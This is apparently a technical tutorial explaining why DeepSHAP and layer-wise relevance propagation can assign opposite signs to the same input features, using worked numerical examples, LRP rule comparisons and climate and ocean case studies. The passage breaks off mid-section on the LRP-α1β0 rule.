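# Why DeepSHAP can give negative relevance where layer-wise relevance propagation gives positive values

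## What a signed heatmap says and how the two methods make one

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a signed number, called its attribution or relevance, for its share in that output. When the input is an image or a map, each pixel gets a number, and software usually colours the positive ones red and the negative ones blue. Two common methods for neural networks are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, and DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a fast approximation to the Shapley value from game theory. Both are meant to separate the pixels that raised the output from those that lowered it, but for the same network and image, the same pixel is sometimes positive in the LRP map and negative in the DeepSHAP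 map.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) found opposite signs in a climate science example in *Finding the right XAI method*. They trained a network to predict the decade from an annual map of air temperature, using climate simulations from 1920 to 2080. Each map has 144 by 95 grid points. For the year 2068, they computed a DeepSHAP map and an LRP map of the same prediction and found that the two "display contrary signs of relevance in some areas", but agree over Australia and the Antarctic. They looked most closely at the North Atlantic, where a patch of ocean cools as the planet warms. Labe and Barnes had earlier found that this patch contributes to the prediction in every decade. A climate scientist can therefore get a different answer from each map about whether the cooling counted for or against the network's choice.

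### The network and its outputs

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. As long as no neuron's sum crosses zero as the pixels change, the network is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

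The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

For example, a single neuron with two input pixels and no bias might output ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). If the image has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the weighted sum is 6 − 2 = 4, which is positive, so the output is also 4.

### What the sign refers to

The sign of an attribution depends on which network output is being explained. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested a network that decides whether circular or square frames cover more pixels in an image. A pixel on a circle should have a positive attribution for the class "circles" and a negative one for the class "squares". LRP follows the same convention and can start from any logit. *Faster ISNet for Background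 Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes positive relevance as evidence for that logit's class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

An attribution also differs from a slope. The slope, or gradient, of the output with respect to a pixel measures how the output changes when that pixel increases slightly. An attribution concerns the pixel's actual value. The simplest attribution method, input×gradient, multiplies the slope by this value. In the example neuron, the second pixel has a slope of −1 and a value of 2, so input×gradient gives it an attribution of −2. If its value were −2, the slope would still be −1, but the attribution would be +2.

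Any such number implies a comparison. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out that weight times value in a linear model is a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, and that other comparisons may be just as reasonable. The input that supplies the comparison values is the reference input, often called the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues likewise state that the correct signs for their circles and squares assume a blank reference image. If the reference already had a filled pixel at the same spot, that pixel would have changed nothing and its attribution should be zero.

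Many methods satisfy completeness, which requires the attributions of all pixels to add up to the output for the image minus the output for the reference input. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call it efficiency. Completeness constrains the signs of the attributions. Suppose an image has a logit of 4. The attributions must add up to +4 if the reference has a logit of 0, but to −3 if the reference has a logit of 7. In the second case at least one pixel must have a negative attribution, although the network and the image are unchanged.

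### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average increase in profit when that employee joins, taken over all the groups that might already be there. With N as the set of all players and |S| as the number of players in S, the value for player i is

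φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that player i brings to the group S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To explain a network, the pixels take the part of the players and the output takes the part of the profit. A pixel that is "present" has its value from the image, and one that is "absent" has its value from the reference input. With an all-zero reference, the example neuron gives this game:

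| Pixels present | Input to the neuron | Output v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | (3, 0) | 6 |
| second only | (0, 2) | 0 |
| both | (3, 2) | 4 |

With two players, both weights in the formula are ½. The first pixel gets ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 0) = 5, and the second gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 6) = −1. The total is 4, as completeness requires. The second pixel has no effect on its own, because the neuron stays below its threshold, but it lowers the output by 2 when the first pixel is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0 and −2.

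The exact calculation requires the output for every subset of pixels. That is four outputs here and 2^13,680 for one of the temperature maps, so in practice everyone who works with images uses an approximation.

### Relevance passed backwards in shares

LRP starts from the output, taking the chosen logit as the total relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the next layer down in the same way, and so on down to the pixels.

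In the example, the first pixel contributes 6 to the weighted sum and the second contributes −2, giving an output of 4. The basic LRP rule assigns them 6/4 and −2/4 of that output, so their relevance is 6 and −2. These values have the same signs as the Shapley values but different sizes, because LRP uses only the neuron's activity for this image, not what its output would be with one pixel missing.

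LRP keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the input features add up to the output. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) describes this as LRP's conservation property. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that conservation is only approximate in real networks, because of the bias terms and the small constants that keep the divisions stable. LRP also has several rules for forming the shares, and some of them drop negative shares altogether.

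LRP has no setting for a reference input, but Higgs and colleagues class it with input×gradient as a method with an implicit baseline. For the basic rule, this baseline amounts to zero.

### Why pixels make the comparison harder

A pixel can't be absent the way an employee can, because the network expects a number at every position. "Removing" a pixel therefore means replacing its value. Chen and colleagues describe the main options. The replacement can be a fixed baseline value, a value from other images chosen without regard to the remaining pixels (the marginal approach), or a value from images that are consistent with those pixels (the conditional approach). Each choice defines a different game and can therefore give different Shapley values.

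A fixed value is simple but somewhat arbitrary. If black stands for "absent", a black pixel cannot receive any credit, even when the network relies on it. Zero may also mean different things in different encodings. Chen and colleagues give a linear model with gender as one feature. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if zero means male and −10 if zero means female, even though the two models are equivalent. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly argue that an attribution should not change when a temperature is in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Measuring from zero breaks this requirement and can reverse the sign, because −5 °C is below zero but the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 23 °F, is above it.

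Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values. If one pixel takes its value from another image while its neighbours keep theirs, the resulting mixture may look like nothing in the training data. The conditional approach is meant to avoid this, but it is hard to carry out with continuous values because two images almost never share an exact value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that in the extreme case, where every value in the explained input is unique in the data, fixing any one feature leaves only that input as a match. All features then get equal attributions, regardless of the model.

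The sign of input×gradient also depends on the range of the input values. Brightness in a photograph usually runs from zero (black) upwards, so input×gradient has the same sign as the slope wherever it is not zero. Climate researchers often standardise their data by subtracting the mean at each grid point and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then represents average conditions, as Higgs and colleagues point out, and every pixel below its average has a negative value. At those pixels, input×gradient has the opposite sign to the slope.

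### Removal in the definition, a backward pass in the computation

Bommer and colleagues draw a common but too simple contrast when they attribute the opposite signs in their maps to a difference in kind between the two methods. They write that DeepSHAP relies on feature removal and a modified form of gradient backpropagation, whereas the LRP rule they used is equivalent to input×gradient.

SHAP values are defined in terms of removal. Lundberg and Lee define them as the Shapley values of the output one would expect if only some of the features were known. DeepSHAP approximates these values without removing groups of pixels in turn. It runs the network on the image and on a reference input, then passes multipliers, which are ratios of changes between the two runs, from the output back to the pixels. In their survey of 24 algorithms, Chen and colleagues list DeepSHAP under marginal removal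 because it estimates values defined by that kind of removal. They also list it as biased because its estimates can differ systematically from those values.

With an all-zero reference, the example neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU output both rise from 0 to 4, so DeepSHAP treats the ReLU as a straight line of slope 1. It gives the pixels 6 and −2, the same values as LRP. The exact Shapley values are 5 and −1. DeepSHAP's values differ from these because it never evaluates the neuron at (3, 0) or (0, 2), where one pixel is absent.

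Lundberg and Lee write that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP builds, with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero. This condition is stronger than using an all-zero reference image, because biases can make inner neurons active even when every pixel is zero. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) includes SHAP in its table of removal-based methods, but not DeepSHAP or LRP. It cites a result by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT, LRP and input×gradient are all modified gradient backpropagations. DeepSHAP and LRP thus both use a backward pass, but they differ in what they pass back and in what they compare the image with.

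According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), methods that switch features on and off, such as KernelSHAP, are unreliable for continuous inputs because they may fail to recover the model they explain. Bommer and colleagues cite this work to explain DeepSHAP's weaker score in one of their tests. But DeepSHAP does not switch pixels on and off, and the 2022 result concerns the recovery of a model's coefficients, not the sign of an attribution.

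### The short answer

The signs differ most often because LRP compares a pixel with zero, while DeepSHAP compares it with typical data, a background set of reference inputs that the user supplies. If a pixel is above zero but below its typical value, the two comparisons have opposite signs.

Higgs and colleagues offer some evidence on how much the choice of comparison affects the sign. They trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables, and derived two reference explanations from the system's equations, one suited to methods with an implicit baseline and one to methods with a chosen baseline. Each group of methods agreed with the signs of its own reference in 90 to 100% of the scored cases, but with those of the other reference in only 65 to 76%. They used exact Shapley values and no images, so these figures don't measure how often DeepSHAP and LRP disagree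 on pixels.

Opposite signs can also arise because the two maps explain different outputs, the LRP rule passes on only positive shares, the network's response curves between the reference and the image, the effect of one pixel depends on others, or DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value poorly. One or more of these causes probably explains the opposite signs in the temperature maps for 2068. Bommer and colleagues gave DeepSHAP an all-zero reference, but they had already subtracted the training mean at every grid point, so the reference was the mean training map.

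## Check that both maps explain the same output

The two maps may explain different outputs, because users usually start LRP from a logit but often run SHAP methods on the softmax probability. A pixel can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability if it raises another class's logit more. Two maps of "the prediction for class A" may therefore give that pixel opposite signs even without any difference between the methods. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), current attribution methods generally don't clearly distinguish between the two outputs.

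### A pixel that raises the logit and lowers the probability

Take a network with two pixels, x and y, and two classes, A and B:

logit A = 2x + 3y

logit B = 3x

Both pixels are 1 in the image and 0 in the reference input. For the image, logit A is 5 and logit B is 3.

On logit A, x contributes 2 and y contributes 3. The basic LRP rule divides the total relevance of 5 in proportion to these contributions, so x gets +2 and y gets +3. The exact Shapley values are also +2 and +3, because adding x raises logit A by 2 whether or not y is present.

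With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit A − logit B))

The Shapley value of x for this probability follows from these outputs:

| Pixels present | Logit A | Logit B | Difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| x only | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.269 |
| y only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.953 |
| both | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.881 |

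Adding x to the empty set changes the probability by 0.269 − 0.500 = −0.231. Adding it when y is present changes the probability by 0.881 − 0.953 = −0.072. The average is about −0.15. The same calculation gives y about +0.53, and the two values add up to 0.38, the rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.881.

For the difference of logits, 3y − x, the pixel x gets −1 and y gets +3. So x gets +2 for logit A, −1 for the difference of logits and −0.15 for A's probability. An LRP map of logit A and a SHAP map of A's probability therefore have opposite signs at x, although the two methods agree exactly on logit A.

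Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a pixel's Shapley values across the classes add up to zero. Here x has −0.15 for class A and +0.15 for class B. In a two-class network, picking the wrong class from the software's output reverses every sign in a probability map.

### When the two signs differ

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the slope of a probability depends on the slopes of all the logits. With z for logits and p for probabilities, their formula for class c amounts to

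∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x).

The sum is the average slope over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel raises the probability of class c only if it raises that class's logit by more than this average. In the example, the average is 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 3 = 2.12, which is more than A's slope of 2, so the probability of A falls as x increases. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same condition for proportional changes in a feature.

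Slopes describe only small changes, but *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an exact rule of the same form for changes of any size. The rule weights each class by the change in its probability divided by the change in the logarithm of that probability. Between the zero reference and the image, A gets 72% of the total weight and B gets 28%. The weighted average of the effects of x is then 2.28, again more than 2, and x's share of the probability change is −0.19. The Shapley value is −0.15, which differs in size but has the same sign.

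A pixel like x is a "weak positive contributor" in the terms of Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Write a for the amount that a feature adds to the logit of its class and b for the amount it adds to another class's logit. The feature is a weak positive contributor if

1 < e^a < weighted average of e^b over the other classes,

where the weights are the probabilities of the other classes without the feature, rescaled to add up to 1. For x, e² is about 7.4 and e³ is about 20.1, so both conditions hold. Cai and colleagues prove that such a feature always gets a negative attribution for the probability. Their proof assumes that one can remove the feature cleanly and covers a single removal, whereas a Shapley value averages over many.

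With more than two classes, the sign also depends on how probable each competing class is. Suppose a pixel adds 1 to logit A, 2 to logit B and nothing to logit C. It lowers the probability of A only if B accounts for more than about 27% of the probability not assigned to A. The same pixel can therefore count for A in one image and against it in another, even if its effects on the logits are the same in both.

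This also means that a blue patch on the object need not be an error. Fur may raise the logit for "cat" but raise that for "dog" even more. The same could happen with neighbouring decades in a climate classifier, where a warm pixel may favour the 2060s over the 1990s but the 2070s even more.

### Which output to use for the comparison

A single logit has a sign problem of its own. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. Subtracting 3x from both logits in the example gives

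logit A = 3y − x

logit B = 0.

The new network makes exactly the same predictions for every image, but LRP from logit A now gives x a value of −1 instead of +2. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) calls this effect "sign collapse" in class activation maps, which are heatmaps made from weighted sums of a network's internal feature maps. A shift that doesn't change the softmax output can turn positive weights negative and make highlighted regions disappear. Lerma and Lucas show that two training runs could produce equivalent classifiers with very different logit maps, but they don't measure how often this happens.

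One remedy is to subtract a pixel's average contribution over all classes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend this for DeepLIFT, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) applies the same correction to the weights of the last layer. In the example, x contributes 2.5 on average, so its corrected value for A is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. But the average weights every class equally. Suppose there are ten classes, and a pixel adds 2 to logit A, 3 to the logit of A's only serious rival and nothing to the other eight. Its corrected value for A is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5, even though it reduces A's lead over that rival.

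A comparison with the likely rivals avoids this. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that for Grad-CAM, a common type of class activation map, the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps:

E_c(probability) = p_c × Σₖ pₖ × (E_c(logit) − Eₖ(logit)).

Its example is a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The heatmap for the cat's logit also highlights the dog, but the heatmap for the cat's probability does not. The same algebra applies to input×gradient. With the basic LRP rule, you can also subtract the map for logit B from the map for logit A. In the example with x and y, this gives 2 − 3 = −1 for x and 3 − 0 = +3 for y, which are the Shapley values of the logit difference.

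There are also good reasons not to explain the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output that converts the sum of two inputs, the logit, into a probability. If the inputs are 50 and 0, their DeepLIFT scores are 0.5 and 0. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, because the probability is already close to 1 and the two inputs share the same rise of 0.5. The first input now contributes twice as much to the logit but gets half the score. This argument concerns the size of the scores, not their sign.

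Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities because the training loss depends on them, but make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the output is near 0 or 1. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability, for which the Shapley value of x is about −0.35.

Experiments disagree on whether it is better to explain the logit or the probability. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, methods that integrate gradients along a path did better on logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests a method of this type and reports that switching from the probability to the logit worsened its score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Neither result shows which sign is correct. When comparing two maps, using the same output for both matters more than which output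 is used.

A pixel's Shapley value can have opposite signs for the logit difference and the probability when the pixel's effect depends on other pixels. Suppose pixel x lowers the logit difference from 0 to −1 when it is alone, but raises it from 4 to 6 when pixel y is present. Its Shapley value on the logit difference is +0.5. The probability changes by −0.231 and +0.016, which average about −0.11. The rise from 4 to 6 barely changes the probability because it is already near 1. Both maps must therefore use the same scale, as well as the same class or pair of classes.

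### Six sign changes in an ocean study

Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared LRP and SHAP on a network that assigns each point of the ocean to one of six regimes. The regimes, labelled A to F, differ in which physical processes dominate the circulation. The network classifies one grid point at a time from eight input features: wind stress curl (the rotation in the wind's pull on the water), the Coriolis effect, ocean depth, sea level, and the north–south and east–west gradients of depth and sea level. They trained it on the global ocean outside the Atlantic and explained its predictions for the Atlantic.

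The network is Bayesian, so its weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Clare and colleagues drew an ensemble of ordinary networks from these distributions and explained each one with SHAP and with LRP-ε, a stabilised form of the basic rule. The eight features have only 256 subsets, so they could calculate exact SHAP values, and DeepSHAP's approximation errors don't affect the results. The hidden layers use tanh, so the equivalence of basic LRP and input×gradient in ReLU networks doesn't apply.

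They summarised the typical relevance of the features in each regime as low, medium or high, with a sign. Six entries change sign between the methods:

| Regime | Feature | LRP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wind stress curl | medium, negative | medium, positive |
| A | east–west gradient of sea level | high, negative | high, positive |
| B | ocean depth | medium, negative | medium, positive |
| D | Coriolis effect | medium, negative | medium, positive |
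| F | wind stress curl | medium, negative | high, positive |
| F | Coriolis effect | medium, negative | medium, positive |

In all six cases, LRP is negative and SHAP is positive. The disagreement can therefore go in either direction, so a general tendency of SHAP towards negative values can't explain it.

Clare and colleagues attribute some of the differences between their SHAP and LRP values to the outputs being explained. Their SHAP values show whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of one particular regime, so there is one set for each of the six regimes. They have only one set of LRP values, which they describe as covering all regimes at once. At about 60° north, for example, wind stress curl raises the probability of regime A, but also of C and E. They suggest that the feature may hinder more than it helps when all regimes are considered together, which would agree with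 LRP.

This account of the mismatch is plausible, but it does not show how much the mismatch matters. Adding up the SHAP values over all six regimes would not give a counterpart to the LRP values, because the six probabilities add up to 1 and the total for every feature is therefore zero. Starting LRP separately from each regime's logit would give six sets of values to compare with the six sets from SHAP. Without that comparison, one can't tell how many of the sign changes would remain. The methods also measure from different reference inputs, which alone could have changed some signs.

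Clare and colleagues also found that some disagreements occur where the network is uncertain, spreading its probability over several regimes, as with the sea-level gradient in regime A. But ocean depth in regime B changes sign even though the network is generally confident there.

They conclude that the two methods broadly agree. The methods agree more on which features matter than on the direction of their effect. The summary has 42 entries, because the two depth gradients share a column. Both methods give medium or high relevance in 22 of these entries, and the signs differ in six of those 22.

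### Display choices that change the apparent sign

Summarizing attributions across a regime can also create a disagreement. In regime D, the Coriolis effect is strongly helpful at high latitudes and irrelevant at middle latitudes according to SHAP, but unhelpful mainly at middle latitudes according to LRP. The regime's single entry therefore compares a positive SHAP value from high latitudes with a negative LRP value from middle latitudes. Visualization software can create similar disagreements.

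A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, and each gets its own attribution. Suppose these are +0.5 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.4 for blue. A program that sums them will give the pixel −0.1, while one that keeps the value with the largest magnitude will give it +0.5. In climate data the channels may be different physical quantities. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, from two wind components and the total water vapour in the air. If these channels are summed, a negative contribution from wind could hide a positive one from moisture.

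Averaging over samples has a similar effect. If a pixel has a value of +1 in nine images and −12 in the tenth, its average is −0.3. Clare and colleagues instead plotted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of LRP values over their ensemble. In many areas, the values for the depth gradients were strongly negative at the 25th percentile and strongly positive at the 75th. Their main maps leave a point white if its sign changes between these percentiles, so a white point may be either uncertain or irrelevant.

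Some programs set all negative values to zero before plotting. Grad-CAM does this by default, but *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* argues for keeping the unclipped heatmap because some regions may count against the prediction. Plotting absolute values is more misleading when comparing signs, since it turns −0.15 into +0.15.

The colour scale can also make a positive value look negative. If the values run from −1 to +5 and the software stretches a blue-white-red scale over that range, white falls at +2 and a pixel at +1 looks blue. Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 moves zero to about 0.17. Dividing by the largest absolute value, as Clare and colleagues did for LRP, keeps every sign.

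Finally, the same colour can mean different things in the two maps. Clare and colleagues count a negative SHAP value for regime A as helpful wherever the network predicts a different regime, because it moves the prediction away from A. A blue area in such a map can therefore mark a feature that supported the actual prediction.

### Checklist

- Note the class and the output that each map explains: logit, logit difference, probability or log-probability. Check the code, since a caption that says "prediction" could mean any of them.
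- Add up the raw values in the SHAP map and check completeness for the stated output. A total above 1 or below −1 can't come from a probability.
- Run both methods on the same logit for the same image. If the signs now agree, the mismatch between outputs caused the disagreement.
- Repeat the comparison for the logit of the class minus the logit of its strongest rival. A pixel that changes sign here supports the rival more than the class.
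- Compare the raw numbers for one image and one channel before any summing, averaging, clipping or taking of absolute values.
- Plot both maps on colour scales that are symmetric around zero.
- If the raw values for the same output still have opposite signs, go on to the LRP rule.

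## Identify the LRP rule and what its positive values mean

If both maps explain the same logit, the LRP rule is the next thing to check, because some rules can't give any pixel a negative value when the logit is positive. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) required only that a rule conserve relevance, which many formulas do. As a warning, they gave a formula that shares relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution. It gives every input the sign of the output, which they considered unrealistic for many classification problems. Yet LRP-α1β0, a now common setting of a rule they proposed in the same paper, has the same effect.

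### The rules

Let xᵢ be the value of pixel or neuron i, wᵢⱼ its weight in neuron j of the next layer, and bⱼ the bias of neuron j. The contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron's weighted sum is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. A superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of each term, so zⱼ⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to j, including the bias if it is positive. Each rule determines how much of neuron j's relevance Rⱼ goes to i. The relevance of i is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

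The table shows the main rules applied to the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) from the first example, where the contributions are 6 and −2 and the output is 4.

| Rule | Relevance passed from j to i | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 6 | −2 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) | 4.8 | −1.6 |
| LRP-α2β1 | Rⱼ × (2zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) | 8 | −4 |
| LRP-α1β0 | Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | 4 | 0 |
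| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | Rⱼ × xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Flat rule | Rⱼ / number of inputs | 2 | 2 |

LRP-z can produce huge shares when zⱼ is close to zero. LRP-ε prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but some relevance is lost. In the table, the two pixels get a total of only 3.2.

LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1 are settings of a general rule that weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. Bach and colleagues add the two weighted terms and require α + β = 1, so β is −1 in their version of LRP-α2β1. Other authors subtract the second term, so β is 1 for the same setting.

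LRP-γ increases the positive weights. If the inputs are not negative, it approaches LRP-α1β0 as γ grows. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says that LRP-γ disproportionately favours positive evidence, and that users have to adjust γ, ε, α and β to the dataset.

Negative inputs, which are normal in standardised climate data, can make the simple γ rule reverse signs. For example, two pixels with values −2 and −3 and weights 1 and −1 contribute −2 and +3, which sum to 1. LRP-z gives them relevances of −2 and +3. With γ = 1, the positive weight doubles, so the contributions become −4 and +3 and sum to −1. Dividing by this negative sum reverses the signs, giving relevances of +4 and −3. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) sets out a generalised γ rule for such inputs. In this example it gives −0.5 and +1.5, the same signs as LRP-z.

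A composite rule uses different rules in different layers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual combination for image networks, which applies LRP-z or LRP-ε to the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-α1β0 or LRP-α2β1 to the convolutional layers below them. Many users also apply the flat rule to the first layer.

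### Why LRP-z equals input×gradient

Max-pooling keeps the largest value from a small group of neurons. If a network has only ReLU and max-pooling between its linear layers, LRP-z gives each pixel its value times the slope of the logit with respect to that pixel. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in *Not Just a Black Box*. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved it by induction in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) derived it from a more general result in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

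The proof treats each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1 that receives its own share of the relevance. The claim is that every neuron j has relevance Rⱼ = xⱼ × ∂S/∂xⱼ, where S is the logit.

1. **Last layer.** The logit is S = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ + b. LRP-z gives neuron j the share (xⱼwⱼ/S) × S = xⱼwⱼ, and wⱼ is the slope of S with respect to xⱼ.
2. **ReLU layer.** Suppose the claim holds for the neurons j of one layer. An active neuron has xⱼ = zⱼ, so the relevance it passes to input i is (xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) × xⱼ × ∂S/∂xⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ × ∂S/∂xⱼ. An inactive neuron has xⱼ = 0 and passes on nothing, and no slope passes through it either. Adding up gives Rᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ∂S/∂xⱼ over the active neurons, which is xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ by the chain rule.
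3. **Max-pooling.** All relevance goes to the largest input. The slope is 1 for that input and 0 for the others, so the claim still holds.

Repeating the second and third steps down to the first layer proves the claim for the pixels.

A network with two hidden neurons shows the steps in numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ − x₁)

logit = h₁ − h₂

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ have values 4 and 1, and the logit is 3. LRP-z gives h₁ a relevance of 4 and h₂ a relevance of −1. It then passes 4 from h₁ to the first pixel, 1 to the second and −1 to the bias. It passes 2 from h₂ to the first pixel and −3 to the second. The totals are 6 and −2 for the pixels and −1 for the bias. The slopes of the logit with respect to the pixels are 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 − 3 = −2, and multiplying them by the pixel values also gives 6 and −2.

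### Where the equality fails

The proof holds only if xⱼ/zⱼ, the ratio of a neuron's output to its weighted sum, equals the slope of the activation function. Ancona and colleagues show that for any activation function f, LRP-ε with a very small ε amounts to ordinary backpropagation with f(z)/z in place of the slope f′(z). For an active ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1. For tanh at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 but the slope is only 0.07. Both are positive, but LRP gives such a neuron more weight than input×gradient does, which can change the sign of a sum over several neurons.

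Even a single sigmoid neuron can reverse the sign. At z = −1 its output is 0.27, so the ratio of output to input is −0.27, but the slope is +0.20. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They suspect this happens because the ratio becomes extremely large near z = 0.

The bias can also reverse the sign of a pixel's relevance. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3 − x) for a pixel x with value 1. Its output is 2, and LRP-z gives −1 to the pixel and 3 to the bias. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, the pixel gets (−1)/(−1) × 2 = +2. It also gets +2 if the software redistributes the bias's share to the inputs, an option that Bach and colleagues mention.

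A large ε reduces relevance by a larger proportion in neurons with small sums. In the two-neuron network, h₂ has a sum of 1 and h₁ has a sum of 4, so as ε grows, the negative share that the second pixel gets from h₂ shrinks faster than the positive share from h₁. Once ε exceeds 8, the pixel's total becomes positive. But if only the last layer has a large ε, the whole map shrinks by the same factor without changing any signs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes using ε = 1 in this way, in the fully connected classification layer.

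The equality also requires LRP to start from the logit. If the logit is −2 and the code starts from +1 instead, every pixel gets −½ times its input×gradient value, which reverses all the signs.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not meet the conditions of the proof because they multiply activations together and rescale them. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that a modified input×gradient still reproduces LRP. During the backward pass, their code holds constant the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the standard deviation used for rescaling. The network's output stays the same, but ordinary backpropagation then yields LRP values. They extended the method to AttnLRP, a variant that also assigns relevance to the attention weights,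 and their code ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

The modification improved results in a test by Arras and colleagues, who explained why language models chose a singular or plural verb and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two words with the highest relevance. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP, 69% with LRP, 37% with plain input×gradient and 24% with random values.

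### What the sign of LRP-z means

In a network that meets the conditions, a pixel's LRP-z relevance therefore has the same sign as the slope if the pixel's value is positive, and the opposite sign if the pixel's value is negative. In a photograph whose brightness values start at zero, positive relevance means that the logit would fall if the pixel became slightly darker. A pixel whose value is zero always gets zero relevance.

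On a standardised temperature map, by contrast, positive relevance in an unusually cold patch means that slight warming would lower the logit, so the cold supports the predicted class.

Neighbouring pixels can have opposite signs for no visible reason, because slopes in deep networks vary erratically from one pixel to the next, an effect called gradient shattering. Ancona and colleagues tested how well several gradient-based methods, including LRP-ε, predict the change in the output when groups of features are set to zero. On the deep image network Inception V3, all of them predicted the sign of the change poorly. A single negative (blue) pixel in an LRP-z map of a deep network is therefore weak evidence that the pixel lowers the output.

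### Why LRP-α1β0 gives only one sign

LRP-α1β0 passes relevance from neuron j to input i according to

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ.

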